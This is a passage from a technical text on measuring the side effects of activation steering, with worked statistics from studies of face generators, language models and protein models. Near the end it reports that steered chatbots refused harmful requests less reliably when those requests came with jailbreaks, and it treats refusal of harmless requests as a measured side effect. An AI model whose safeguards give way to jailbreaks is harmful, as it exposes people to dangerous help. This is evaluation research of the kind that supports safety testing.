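An attribute classifier can falsely detect a side effect or miss a real one. Wu and colleagues found that classifiers might miss lipstick on a man or gray hair on a woman, because they had been trained on photographs in which these attributes were correlated with gender. They therefore ignored the sign of a logit and used only its change, which matched the visible change better. But if a lipstick classifier's logit depends partly on how feminine a face looks, steering gender can still change the logit without adding any lipstick.

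The risk is greater when the same classifier supplied the labels for learning the direction, as in Shen and colleagues' method. If the classifier's age score depends partly on masculinity, it will select masculine faces as examples of old ones. It will then score the steered faces as older because they are more masculine, so some of the measured change in age could be a change in gender.

One remedy is to train the scorer on data in which the attributes are independent. Canby and colleagues did this for their validation probes because they wanted to measure changes in the grammatical number of a sentence's subject separately from changes in the number of another noun nearby. They discarded training sentences until neither number predicted the other, so that relying on one number would not help a probe predict the other.

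Another remedy is to have people label the images. In *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*, Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) wanted to test what causes gender classifiers to make mistakes, so they needed sets of faces that differed in as few attributes as possible. Labelling faces with another classifier would have let its biases affect their results, so they had people label 5,000 generated faces and learned their steering directions from these labels. They then generated 1,000 grids of eight images. Each grid showed one face with every combination of light or dark skin, shorter or longer hair, and male or female appearance.

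Five people rated every image in the grids for each of eight properties, including age, facial hair, makeup and how fake the image looked. The analysis used these ratings instead of the attributes the generator was supposed to produce. In one grid, raters saw a man where the steering was supposed to produce a woman. The raters agreed well, with a median standard deviation of about a tenth of the scale for most attributes. The whole project collected 520,000 ratings in about 10 hours, at 1.2 cents each, or about $6,200 in total.

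The grids showed side effects even though Balakrishnan and colleagues had adjusted each direction to run parallel to the other attributes' boundaries, which should have kept those attributes from changing. Lengthening a man's hair often gave him a beard. The beards may have made long-haired men easier to recognize as men, which may have distorted the study's finding that the software made no more mistakes on them than on short-haired men. Because the raters had scored facial hair, the researchers could at least adjust for it.

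Human ratings are also imperfect, since raters, like classifiers, may judge a person's gender partly by hair length. But raters haven't learned from the generator's training photographs, so a side effect that both people and classifiers report is less likely to be an artifact of the scoring.

### Twenty-nine directions in Claude 3 Sonnet

Anthropic's 2024 study of feature steering was an early attempt to fill in a cross-effect matrix for a large language model. Anthropic ran the same tests on all 29 directions, covering nine kinds of social bias and the model's multiple-choice answers about abortion and immigration.

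Some cross-effects were larger than the intended ones. Increasing the coefficient of a direction for anti-abortion views from the lowest to the highest value in the usable range raised the share of anti-abortion answers by 50 percentage points and the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6 points. The same increase for the direction that responded to text about immigrants taking jobs raised the share of anti-immigration answers by only 3.9 points. The anti-abortion direction didn't seem to respond to text about immigration, so nobody could have predicted its effect on immigration answers from the passages that activated it. Anthropic's researchers had chosen the directions by the text they responded to, which doesn't have to match their effect on the output.

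The model may have learned that certain political opinions go together, in which case any method of changing one opinion could change the other. An experiment with prompts supports this explanation. Durmus (2024), in *Appendix to “Evaluating Feature Steering”*, reports what happened when researchers told the unsteered model to hold a particular view on abortion and then asked it about immigration:

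| Instructed view on abortion | Anti-immigration answers |
|---|---|
| Strongly supports abortion rights | 40.9% |
| Generally supports abortion rights | 16.3% |
| Mixed feelings | 34.2% |
| Generally opposes abortion | 51.5% |
| Strongly opposes abortion | 48.5% |

The instructions never mentioned immigration, yet they changed the answers about it by up to 35 points. Prompting for the target is therefore a useful comparison for steering. If a side effect also appears when we ask for the target in words, the direction may be accurate and the two attributes may be linked in the model. Plotting side effects at each strength also helps, because a single slope would hide that the share of anti-immigration answers in the table falls, rises and then falls slightly again.

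The study was small by later standards, covering 29 of the millions of features in Claude 3 Sonnet's sparse autoencoder. It estimated each answer's probability from only ten samples, which made small side effects hard to detect.

### Sixty-seven behaviors in three models

In August 2026, Ong and colleagues published a much larger matrix for each of three open language models: Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. They listed 67 behaviors in seven groups, including coding, tutoring, emotional support and safety. The behaviors ranged from using analogies to detecting harmful intent. For each behavior, they computed a difference-of-means direction from about 50 pairs of prompts.

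A direction has a row in the matrix only if it significantly changed its target behavior as intended. This left 52 directions in each Gemma model and 47 in Qwen. The matrix still has columns for the other behaviors, because they may change by accident even if the researchers can't steer them deliberately.

The study used 96 prompts, divided into six sets of 16. For each direction, the five coefficients covered the widest range in which the model produced all of the text without too much repetition and with a rise of at most 20% in perplexity under the unsteered model. The whole matrix required about 128,000 generated texts per model.

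A judge model, Gemma-4-31B, scored every text for all 67 behaviors, nearly all on a scale from 1 to 4. Ong and colleagues averaged the four possible ratings, weighted by the probability the judge gave each, rather than taking the most likely one. This average picks up changes too small to change the most likely rating. A second judge from another model family rescored some of the texts, and its scores had a rank correlation of 0.93 with the first judge's.

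They then multiplied each average slope by the width of the direction's coefficient range. This gives the total change in a behavior's score across the usable range, so directions with different ranges can be compared within a model.

#### Correcting for thousands of tests

With 52 directions and 66 off-target behaviors, each Gemma model needs 3,432 significance tests. If steering had no side effects at all, testing each entry at the 5% level would still produce about 172 false alarms. Ong and colleagues used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the entries that pass:

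1. Sort the m p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Find the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most 0.05 × k/m.
3. Call the first k entries significant.

In Gemma-3-4B, 1,124 entries passed, so the cutoff was about 0.05 × 1,124/3,432 ≈ 0.016. The correction is meant to limit false alarms to about 5% of the passing entries, or 56. A stricter correction, meant to avoid even one false alarm, would divide 0.05 by 3,432 and miss many real side effects.

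#### How common and how large the side effects were

| | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entries tested | 3,432 | 3,432 | 3,102 |
| Significant side effects | 1,124 (33%) | 1,676 (49%) | 1,562 (50%) |
| Average number per direction | 22 | 32 | 33 |
| Median size, in points | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Share larger than half a point | 7% | 23% | 22% |

Individual directions varied widely around the averages. In Gemma-3-4B, the direction for taking initiative significantly changed 36 other behaviors, while the one for detecting harmful intent changed nine. Steering that model to explain its policies clearly had the largest side effect, raising its initiative score by 1.09 points, more than a third of the distance from 1 to 4.

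The median sizes cover only the significant side effects. A change typically had to reach 0.10–0.12 points to be detected, so the median over all pairs would be lower.

The random directions changed the scores by only about 0.007 points, even at 7.5 times the usual coefficient, so the side effects are unlikely to come from disturbing the activations in general. But this control covered only six entries of the matrix and used one random seed, and directions learned from shuffled labels would have been a harder test.

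Better evidence that the matrix is reliable comes from computing it separately on two halves of the prompts. The rank correlation between the two versions was 0.73 in Gemma-3-4B, 0.84 in Gemma-3-12B and 0.86 in Qwen. Of the 100 largest effects in each half, at least 99% had the same sign in the other half.

#### One pattern behind most of the variance

About 64% of the variance in each matrix follows a single pattern, which has the form

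Mᵢⱼ ≈ aᵢbⱼ

Here aᵢ is one number for each direction and bⱼ is one number for each behavior. The pattern is mainly about how terse or elaborate the answers are. Directions with a high aᵢ make the model elaborate, which raises its scores for initiative, giving examples and step-by-step explanation, and lowers its scores for punchy writing and minimal answers. Many of the hundreds of significant entries are therefore largely the same side effect, measured through different behaviors.

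Ong and colleagues checked whether the pattern arose only because the judge gave longer answers higher scores or couldn't tell the 67 behaviors apart. After they removed the part of each score that length predicted, the pattern still explained 71–76% of the variance. When they scored unsteered answers, the strongest pattern explained only 9–10%, so the judge seems to distinguish the behaviors. Steering apparently makes the model's answers more elaborate in content as well as longer.

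Measuring elaboration alone is not enough, because a model can become more willing to help with a dangerous request while its answers stay the same length. In about half of the significant entries, elaboration explained less than half of the effect. It also explained little of the change in safety-related behaviors in the Gemma models, although it explained more in Qwen.

#### Side effects with opposite signs

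For many pairs of behaviors, steering either one significantly changed the other. In 18–26% of these pairs, depending on the model, the two effects had opposite signs. For example, steering Gemma-3-4B to be more thorough made it disclose more uncertainty, but steering it to disclose more uncertainty made it less thorough. One possible reason is that a thorough answer has room for caveats, but an answer focused on caveats leaves out other content.

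Chance doesn't explain these pairs. All 39 opposite-signed pairs in Gemma-3-4B passed a stricter test, which required both effects in a pair to be significant in their own direction. So did 89 of the 90 pairs that had enough data in Gemma-3-12B, and 46 of 53 in Qwen.

The model of flat boundaries uses the same vector to steer an attribute and to read it, so the effect of steering A on B and the effect of steering B on A can't have opposite signs. In a language model, later layers transform the added vector before it affects the output, so the two effects need not be similar and we have to measure both. This asymmetry also makes side effects harder to predict from the directions alone.

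#### Whether people would agree with the judge

The two judges agree closely, but both are language models and could make the same mistakes. Agreement with human ratings was much weaker. One of the study's authors rated at least 20 answers for each of 15 behaviors, correcting ratings that a language model had drafted, without seeing the judge's scores. The rank correlation between these ratings and the judge's scores ranged from 0.30 to 1.00. Only four behaviors reached the researchers' standard of 0.70: detecting harmful intent, empathy, simplicity for beginners, and using analogies.

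The 15 behaviors included initiative and giving examples, whose columns contain many of the largest side effects, and neither reached the standard. With 20 test answers per behavior, a correlation is too imprecise to show that the judge is wrong about them. But for now, the 1.09-point increase in initiative from one direction is only known to be an increase in the judge's scores.

### Choosing which attributes to measure

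Sixty-seven behaviors are only a sample of what could change, so the choice of attributes matters as much as the statistics. Attributes correlated with the target in the training data are a good place to start. In PGGAN's training photographs, age was correlated with gender and eyeglasses, and the age direction changed both. Pose and smile were almost independent of age, and the same direction moved each of them by only 0.03. Attributes whose change would do harm, such as a chatbot's refusal of dangerous requests, are also worth measuring, even if they are unlikely to change.

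Researchers also need to decide what belongs to the target before they see the results. Otherwise, they can count almost any side effect as part of it. Wu and colleagues could not find a single number in StyleGAN2 that changed youth without changing anything else, but they did find separate numbers for wrinkles, gray hair and eyeglasses, which all correlate with age. Most people would call wrinkles part of looking old and eyeglasses a side effect, while gray hair could be either.

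A test can detect a change in an attribute only if the attribute has a chance to appear. Steering may make a model refuse more often, but a test on cake recipes would not show it. Ong and colleagues wrote prompts that gave each group of behaviors a chance to appear without asking for them. For example, "Book me a flight" leaves out so much information that the model could ask a question, state its assumptions or guess. For faces, Wu and colleagues kept only 31 of their 40 attributes, because the other nine were each present or absent in nearly all the generated images.

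Even a careful list of attributes will have gaps, so someone should compare a random sample of steered outputs with their unsteered versions and write down every difference. Balakrishnan and colleagues discovered only after collecting their ratings that changing an image of a dark-skinned man into one of a woman tended to add earrings. Gender classifiers might use earrings as a clue, but the analysis couldn't adjust for them because nobody had rated them. The remedy is to add any new attribute to the list and score the outputs again.

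A broad measure of change can reveal that the list of off-target attributes is missing something. For faces, Shen and colleagues used a face-recognition network to measure how far steering changed a person's identity. For the age direction, the distance was 0.28 in W space, compared with 0.47 and 0.53 in the other two embedding spaces they tested. The distance doesn't show which features changed, and some change is expected because real aging also alters a face. But if identity changes a lot while every off-target attribute on the list stays the same, the list is probably incomplete.

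The list of attributes should be final before anyone computes the matrix, as it was for the 67 behaviors. A researcher who adds an attribute after looking at the outputs has chosen it because it seemed to have changed, so its significance test needs new outputs.

### Showing that an attribute did not change

A score may have changed even if the change isn't statistically significant. The usual test is whether the data rule out a change of zero, and a small or noisy sample rules out very little. Ong and colleagues treat every entry that fails the test as zero, which keeps the matrix simple. But they could typically detect only changes of 0.10–0.12 points or more, so some of the entries set to zero may be real changes about half as large as the median significant one.

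An equivalence test can provide evidence that an attribute stayed nearly the same. The researcher first sets bounds on the change that would be small enough to ignore, and then tests whether the data rule out everything beyond them. The standard method consists of two one-sided tests. For bounds of −d and +d, they are

t₁ = (estimate + d) / standard error

t₂ = (d − estimate) / standard error

The first statistic tests whether the true change is above −d, and the second tests whether it is below +d. Both have to exceed the critical value, about 1.66 for 96 prompts at the 5% level. This is equivalent to the whole 90% confidence interval lying between −d and +d.

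Suppose the bounds are ±0.10 points and steering changes an off-target score by an estimated 0.03. The conclusion depends on the standard error:

| | Standard error 0.03 | Standard error 0.06 |
|---|---|---|
| Usual test against zero (t) | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| t₁ | 4.3 | 2.2 |
| t₂ | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| 90% confidence interval | −0.02 to 0.08 | −0.07 to 0.13 |
| Change within ±0.10? | Yes | Not shown |

Neither result is significantly different from zero. The second is further from significance, but it is still consistent with a change of 0.13. Halving its standard error would take about four times as many prompts, or 384 instead of 96.

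A side effect can also be statistically significant but too small to matter. An estimate of 0.05 with a standard error of 0.015 is significantly different from zero, but its 90% confidence interval, about 0.03 to 0.07, lies within the bounds for a negligible effect.

One of Ong and colleagues' analyses had the same outcome as the second column. They tested whether a direction's similarity to the refusal direction correlated with its effect on refusal. The correlation did not differ significantly from zero in any of the three models. But with only about 50 directions per model, an equivalence test also couldn't show that the correlation lay between −0.2 and 0.2.

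The researcher should set the bounds before seeing the results, based on how the model will be used. Bounds of ±0.10 may be reasonable for humor but far too wide for a chatbot's willingness to explain how to make a weapon. The bounds should apply to the total change over the range of coefficients that will be used. A slope of 0.08 per unit of α lies within ±0.10, but the total change from α = −1 to α = 1 is 0.16.

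Large changes in opposite directions can cancel in the average. To check for them, the researcher can average the absolute change in each output and subtract the average absolute difference between pairs of unsteered outputs that differ only in their random seed. If the upper confidence limit of the result is below an acceptable level, such changes are unlikely to be common.

To claim that steering left every attribute on a list unchanged, researchers must show that each one passes its own equivalence test. They don't need to correct for multiple tests, because a single failure blocks the claim. But the claim becomes harder to establish as the list grows. If each of 20 truly unchanged attributes has a 90% chance of passing and the tests are independent, all of them will pass only about 12% of the time. A long list therefore needs many more prompts than a short one.

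## Checking output quality, unrelated abilities and new kinds of input

A cross-effect matrix covers a fixed list of attributes on one set of prompts. Steering can also make text repetitive or lower a model's score on a mathematics test, and some side effects appear only on prompts unlike the ones in the matrix. Goyal and Daumé, in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, divide specificity, their term for selectivity, into three kinds:

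- *General specificity*: outputs stay fluent and the model keeps its unrelated abilities.
- *Control specificity*: properties closely related to the target stay the same.
- *Robust specificity*: those related properties also stay the same on new kinds of input.

In the case study, the target is to stop chatbots from refusing harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. The closely related property is the refusal of harmful requests. The new inputs are harmful requests combined with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards.

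Goyal and Daumé reviewed 12 earlier papers and benchmarks. Eight tested general specificity, two tested control specificity and none tested robust specificity.

### Fluency and repetition

Many steering studies check text quality with perplexity, usually by having a second model score the generated text. This can fail badly because repetitive text is easy to predict. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2026) compared perplexity with a judge's fluency ratings across 48 combinations of model and method and found a rank correlation of 0. One steered model kept repeating "If you are a carrot, then you are a carrot", which has a low perplexity. Some fine-tuned models had a high perplexity because they wrote ornate but fluent sentences.

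A much simpler measure, the type-token ratio (the number of different words divided by the total number of words), had a correlation of 0.81 with fluency. The carrot sentence has six different words out of ten, so its ratio is 0.6. Repeated ten times, it has six different words out of 100, so its ratio is 0.06. The ratio also falls as ordinary text gets longer, so it is only useful for comparing outputs of similar length. Macocco and colleagues aren't sure it would detect damage subtler than repetition.

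Perplexity tracks fluency in some steered models but not in others. In *Steering Without Breaking*, Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah (2026) steered four diffusion language models, which refine all the words of a text together over many steps. Perplexity and judged fluency agreed well in three of them. In the fourth, LLaDA, strong steering produced repetitive text. When they steered several attributes at a constant strength, LLaDA's average perplexity improved from 7.1 to 5.3, while its fluency fell from 3.56 to 2.20 on a five-point scale.

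The loss budgets for finding the usable range avoid this problem when they measure how well the steered model predicts existing text, because steering can't make that text more repetitive.

### Prompting and fine-tuning as baselines

A side effect counts less against steering if every other way of producing the same behavior also has it. The two obvious alternatives are prompting, which puts an instruction before the user's request, and fine-tuning, which trains the model's weights on examples.

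Macocco and colleagues compared prompting and fine-tuning with three steering methods on 60 concepts, such as "carrot". They used four models, each in a pretrained and an instruction-tuned version. Prompting and fine-tuning added more of the concept than steering did and produced more fluent text. Steering worked in the pretrained models but made the text much less fluent, and it barely worked in the instruction-tuned models. But all three steering methods did better than prompting and fine-tuning at removing toxicity.

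Zhou and colleagues also found that prompting preserved quality but gave weak control. When they controlled one attribute at a time in a model called DREAM, a classifier's average confidence that the text had the attribute was 54% with prompting and 99% with their best-balanced steering method. Fluency was 3.57 with prompting and 2.21 with steering. Which method is better depends on how much fluency we are willing to lose for more control.

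### The AxBench score

AxBench, a 2025 benchmark for steering language models, settles this trade-off with a formula. A judge gives each response 0, 1 or 2 points for how clearly it expresses the target concept (C), how relevant it is to the instruction (I) and how fluent it is (F). The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

O = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

If any of the three is 0, the overall score is 0.

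Suppose the concept is the Golden Gate Bridge and the user asks for a soup recipe. A fluent answer that describes the bridge but barely mentions soup might get C = 2, I = 1 and F = 2, so O = 3/(0.5 + 1 + 0.5) = 1.5. A fluent essay about the bridge with no soup in it gets C = 2, I = 0 and F = 2, which gives a plain average of 1.33 but a harmonic mean of 0. A perfect recipe that never mentions the bridge also scores 0, because C = 0.

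AxBench takes the harmonic mean for each response before averaging across responses, so the essay and the recipe together score 0. Averaging the components first would give C = 1, I = 1 and F = 2, and the method would score 1.2 even though both responses failed.

The formula doesn't measure knowledge, mathematics, social bias or the handling of harmful requests. The relevance judge only checks whether the response is on topic, so a soup recipe with ten times too much salt could still get 2 points. The judge is also only about as reliable as one person. When five people each rated 30 responses, the judge's scores correlated with theirs at 0.58, compared with 0.57 between the people.

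### Twenty-three methods in SteerScope

In October 2026, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, published SteerScope, an evaluation suite with 15 metrics:

| What it covers | Metrics |
|---|---|
| Target | Concept expression |
| Language quality | Fluency |
| Abilities | Relevance to the instruction, exact instruction following, general knowledge, language understanding, mathematics |
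| Safety and reliability | Unsafe answers to harmful requests, refusals of harmless requests, two measures of social bias, truthfulness |
| Properties of the method | Transfer to other languages, data needed, sensitivity to the choice of training examples |

The study tested 23 methods on the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Nineteen methods change activations, two use prompts and two are forms of fine-tuning. The study used 500 target concepts, with 144 training examples each, but the more resource-intensive tests used only 50 concepts.

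Concept expression measures success, and the 11 metrics for quality, abilities and safety measure side effects. Yang and colleagues took the amount by which steering worsened each of the 11 metrics, divided it by the width of that metric's scale, and averaged the results. An average side effect of 0.12 therefore means that the metrics worsened by an average of 12% of their scales. The researchers calculated this average at up to 14 steering strengths per method and plotted it against concept expression, so each adjustable method has a curve instead of a single score. The curves generally rise, so stronger concept expression usually comes with more side effects.

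These are four rows from a separate test of the 2B model, which used English prompts and 50 concepts. The first three columns show changes on two-point scales:

| Method | Gain in concept expression | Loss in relevance | Loss in fluency | Gain in AxBench score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.84 |
| LoRA (fine-tuning) | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.80 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 0.95 |
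| Difference of means | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.22 |

A language model wrote the prompts, one short instruction for each concept. A-PSR uses these instructions to learn a direction at every layer, and varies the direction's strength from token to token. LoRA trains a small set of added weights.

The loss in relevance divided by the gain in concept expression is 0.12 for prompting, 0.37 for A-PSR and 0.84 for difference of means. A-PSR still has the best AxBench score, probably because a response without the concept scores 0 regardless of its other qualities. A method that rarely omits the concept can therefore score well even if its responses are less relevant.

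A-PSR's lead over prompting also depends on enough training data. When Yang and colleagues trained it on 24 examples per concept instead of 144, its average gain in AxBench score on the 2B model was 0.63, compared with 0.79 for prompting in the same test.

#### Why no activation method beat prompting

When all 11 side effects are included, every activation method that expressed the concept more strongly than prompting also had a larger average side effect. At the steering strength with the best AxBench score, A-PSR's average side effect was 0.11 on the 2B model and 0.12 on the 9B model.

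Yang and colleagues suggest that prompting works well because instruction-tuned models have already learned to combine several instructions in one answer, for example by writing about soup and mentioning the bridge. Methods that learn directions by gradient descent get feedback on the model's outputs during training, and they generally had better trade-offs than methods without this feedback, such as difference of means.

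A-PSR still expressed the concept more strongly than prompting did, and someone who needs that may accept the side effects. Steering also has a coefficient that users can adjust, unlike a prompt, and some off-target scores improved at weak settings. On the 2B model, reversing the direction removed some of the gains in general knowledge or turned them into losses, so those gains depended on the direction and weren't an effect of just any small disturbance.

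But prompts can also achieve high concept expression. Yang and colleagues tried a blunter prompt that told the model to include the concept even if it made no sense. On the 9B model, this prompt raised concept expression by 1.45, slightly more than A-PSR's 1.41, but it lowered relevance by 0.51, compared with 0.20 for A-PSR. So the advantage of steering is finer control over the trade-off between concept expression and relevance, rather than higher maximum expression.

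#### Weighting the metrics

Giving all 11 side effects equal weight is arbitrary. A company that makes a homework helper, for example, cares more about mathematics than fluency. To find out how much this matters, Yang and colleagues drew a million random sets of weights and checked whether any other method, at any strength, had both more concept expression and a smaller weighted side effect than prompting.

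When every set of metric weights was equally likely, no method beat prompting in 99.8% of draws for the 2B model and 99.9% for the 9B model. When the draws favored sets that put nearly all the weight on a few metrics, the shares fell to 89% and 92%. The conclusion that no method beats prompting is therefore reliable for someone who cares about many side effects, but less so for someone who cares about only one or two.

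Changing the weights in an average doesn't prevent an improvement in one metric from cancelling a loss in another. If steering made a model refuse fewer requests of every kind, the score for refusing harmless requests would improve and the score for unsafe answers would get worse. With equal weights, the average could stay the same even though the model had become less safe. Anyone using the average should also report these two scores separately.

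### Abilities outside the protected benchmarks

Another way to limit side effects is to choose a few benchmarks and reject any coefficient that lowers their scores too much. *How Far Can You Steer?* did this with tests of academic knowledge, science questions and common sense. It accepted a coefficient only if, on all three tests, the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the change in accuracy stayed above a limit. It then repeated the tests on new questions.

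The study covered four models, seven behaviors and both signs of α, for 56 cases in total. With a limit of 1 percentage point, zero was the only usable coefficient in 32 cases. The other 24 were tested on new questions, and to pass, they had to stay within the limit and still change the target behavior significantly. Only nine passed. With a limit of 3 points, 40 of 55 passed, and with 5 points, 43 of 56 did.

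The strict limit may reject many harmless coefficients. Suppose steering changes whether 5% of 1,500 answers are correct, with as many gains as losses. Accuracy stays the same, but the change has a standard error of √(0.05/1,500) ≈ 0.58 points, so the confidence interval extends down to about −1.1 and the coefficient fails the 1-point limit. Confirming that accuracy has fallen by no more than 1 point takes thousands of questions.

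The more serious problem is that the limits protect only the abilities that someone tests. With the coefficients chosen under the 3-point limit, accuracy on GSM8K, which contains school mathematics problems, fell by 10 points on average. Each case used only 64 problems, so the loss was statistically significant in just 14 of the 56 cases. Accuracy may have fallen more on GSM8K than on the protected benchmarks because GSM8K requires a written solution with several steps, where one early mistake can spoil the answer, while the protected benchmarks are multiple choice.

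In Goyal and Daumé's case study, four of the five steering methods had no significant effect on GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark, or on general knowledge in any of the four models. These results may not carry over to another direction or strength, so each new intervention needs its own test, preferably including at least one ability that wasn't used to choose the strength.

### A higher solubility score for a worse protein

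In protein generation, the target score and the quality of the output can diverge widely. In *Off-Manifold Collapse in Guided Protein Language Models*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) steered the protein language model ESM-2 toward solubility in water. They added a difference-of-means direction at every layer and rescaled each activation to its original length. The steered model started from an existing protein and, over ten rounds, kept or replaced each amino acid once. They generated 128 proteins at each steering strength.

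Two other programs scored the results. One predicted the probability that the protein is soluble. The other, ESMFold, predicted its three-dimensional structure and reported its confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. Low confidence suggests that the chain may not fold into a stable shape, as most natural proteins do. These are the results for proteins that started with low solubility:

| α | ESMFold confidence | Predicted solubility | Typicality score |
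|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.659 | 0.124 | 1,226 |
| 0.2 | 0.595 | 0.145 | 1,106 |
| 0.5 | 0.335 | 0.267 | 681 |
| 0.75 | 0.318 | 0.300 | 642 |
| 1 | 0.325 | 0.380 | 674 |

Predicted solubility tripled, but confidence in the structure halved, and nearly all of that loss had happened by α = 0.5. In an extreme case, strong steering produced a chain made entirely of the amino acid glycine. Its predicted solubility was 0.99, but ESMFold's confidence in its structure was only 0.35, so anyone checking only solubility would have picked it as one of the best results.

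Part of the rise in predicted solubility may not be real. When Zhang and colleagues started from proteins that they hadn't selected for low solubility, the score fell from 0.51 to 0.37 as α rose to 0.75. At that strength, the proteins selected for low solubility had a similar score, 0.30, although the two groups had started far apart. We would expect this if steering turned both groups into similar degenerate chains and the predictor gave such chains a middling score.

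#### What happens to the activations

The last column of the table measures how typical the activations are of natural proteins. For each position in a protein, the middle layer of ESM-2 computes 1,280 numbers. Zhang and colleagues compared each number with its average μ and standard deviation σ over about 58 million natural proteins:

score = (1/L) Σᵢ Σ_d ((hᵢ_d − μ_d)/σ_d)²

L is the length of the protein, i runs over its positions and d over the 1,280 numbers. Each squared term averages 1 in natural proteins, so they typically score around 1,280. Steering lowered the score to 642, close to the 604 that ESM-2 gives for random strings of amino acids. Zhang and colleagues call this off-manifold collapse, meaning the activations have left the region that natural proteins occupy.

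A score that is too *low* means that the activations are close to their averages in nearly every respect. No real protein has such activations, because every real protein is unusual in many ways at once. Keeping the length of the activations fixed didn't prevent the collapse.

Something similar happens in language models. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) reports that strong steering can move activations away from their natural distribution, and that the text then gets less fluent and more repetitive. The endless sentence about the carrot roughly corresponds to the glycine chain.

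#### Rejecting collapsed proteins

The score can serve as a quick check on finished proteins. Zhang and colleagues rejected every protein that scored below 1,229. At α = 0.5, with the unselected starting proteins, this filter kept only 16% of the steered proteins, but average structural confidence rose from 0.40 to 0.65 and predicted solubility from 0.40 to 0.49.

The same filter kept half of the unsteered proteins, which had an average structural confidence of 0.72 and a predicted solubility of 0.61. For solubility, steering and then filtering was therefore worse than filtering alone. Steering toward heat resistance worked better. After filtering, the predicted melting temperature was 63.6 °C with steering and 52.1 °C without it, although steering lowered structural confidence from 0.72 to 0.63.

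The filter also misses some failures. It only detects scores that are too low, and Zhang and colleagues note that it isn't designed to catch chains like the glycine one. At α = 2, it accepted every protein steered toward heat resistance, although their average structural confidence was only 0.47. All of these results are computer predictions, and nobody has made the steered proteins in a laboratory. The solubility predictor was right about only 65% of its test proteins.

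### Properties close to the target

General benchmarks are unlikely to detect changes in attributes related to the target, and Ong and colleagues measured widespread cross-effects between behaviors. Control specificity therefore needs its own test, with inputs on which the related attribute should stay the same.

In Goyal and Daumé's case study, steering made the models answer more of the harmless requests, as intended. The models still refused most of the plainly harmful ones, and only a few combinations of model and method showed a significant loss of safety. However, Goyal and Daumé had chosen the coefficients partly to preserve these refusals. They picked the values that, on a separate set of examples, gave the largest gap between the share of harmless requests answered and the share of harmful requests answered. The test therefore shows that steering can preserve a related property when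 someone tunes it to do so on inputs of the same kind.

Steering for a harmless trait can change how often a model refuses harmful requests, according to earlier work that Yang and colleagues review. This side effect can be easy to overlook when the trait seems to have nothing to do with safety.

Yang and colleagues ranked the methods separately by each side effect. The ranking by refusals of harmless requests correlated weakly or negatively with most of the other rankings, so a method that preserves knowledge and fluency may still make a model refuse too often.

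### New kinds of input

Steering can pass every test on familiar inputs and still behave differently on others. Those inputs can differ in language, topic or the form of the answer, or they can be deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave.

#### Other languages

Yang and colleagues tested 50 concepts on the same 20 instructions in English, Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. They kept the strength that had worked best in English and compared each steered answer with the unsteered answer in the same language. These are results for the 2B model, with English first and the average of the other four languages second:

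| Method | Gain in concept expression | Loss in relevance | Loss in fluency | Share of AxBench gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.96 → 1.03 | 0.11 → 0.20 | 0.01 → 0.02 | 100% |
| A-PSR | 1.31 → 1.34 | 0.48 → 0.58 | 0.07 → 0.05 | 92% |
| Difference of means | 0.31 → 0.31 | 0.27 → 0.61 | 0.26 → 0.58 | 46% |
| FLAS | 1.06 → 0.47 | 0.67 → 0.57 | 0.15 → 0.28 | 43% |

Difference of means added as much of the concept in the other languages as in English, but its side effects more than doubled. Measuring only the target would have made the direction seem to transfer perfectly. This pattern was common among the 13 methods with a clear effect in English, of which 11 lost more relevance in the other languages and nine lost more fluency. FLAS, which uses a trained network to move activations in several steps, was an exception because it lost more than half of its effect on the target.

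The AxBench score can also stay the same when the qualities it combines change. Prompting kept 100% of its gain only because stronger concept expression made up for a larger loss in relevance.

Difference of means transferred better in the 9B model, where it kept 88% of its AxBench gain, but its loss in relevance still grew from 0.38 to 0.67.

#### Other topics and free text

*How Far Can You Steer?* learned directions for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, from questions about either politics or language research, then tested each direction on the other topic. The effect had the intended sign in 14 of 16 cases but was statistically significant in only nine. Where the direction clearly worked on its own topic, the median effect on the other topic was less than half as large.

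The same study also learned directions from multiple-choice questions and then let the models write freely. A judge scored each answer from 0 to 4 without knowing how the model had been steered:

| Behavior | Negative α | No steering | Positive α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 |

Sycophancy changed as intended. Hallucination, the tendency to make things up, rose by about 0.22 whether the steering was positive or negative, so the sign made almost no difference. Steering apparently just made the answers somewhat less accurate. The multiple-choice questions could not have revealed this, or that some steered answers never ended. The study excluded 12 of 288 sets of answers because they contained such endless answers.

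#### Adversarial prompts

The most worrying result in Goyal and Daumé's case study was a loss of robust specificity. The steered models still refused most harmful requests in their ordinary form, but they became less safe when the same requests came with jailbreaks. This happened in all four models and with all five methods, including versions designed to preserve refusal of harmful requests. The methods that best achieved the target behavior often reduced safety against jailbreaks the most.

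The case study covers one target and models with at most 8 billion parameters, so it doesn't establish that steering toward other targets has the same effect. It does show that testing control specificity only on ordinary prompts is not enough when people have a reason to look for prompts that break the model.

Goyal and Daumé mention including jailbreaks when tuning the direction or its coefficient as a possible remedy, but they warn that this may not protect against new attacks. Jailbreaks used in tuning also can't test how steering handles unfamiliar input, so some kinds of difficult input have to be kept out of tuning altogether.

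## Predicting side effects before steering

Ong and colleagues generated 1,920 answers to measure the side effects of each steering direction. A forecast made from the unsteered model would take far less computation and could show which attributes most need testing. The simplest forecast uses only the angle between two steering directions. It works fairly well for one face generator and poorly for language models.

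### The linear model of entanglement

Shen and colleagues extend their model of flat boundaries to several attributes at once:

s = ΛNᵀz

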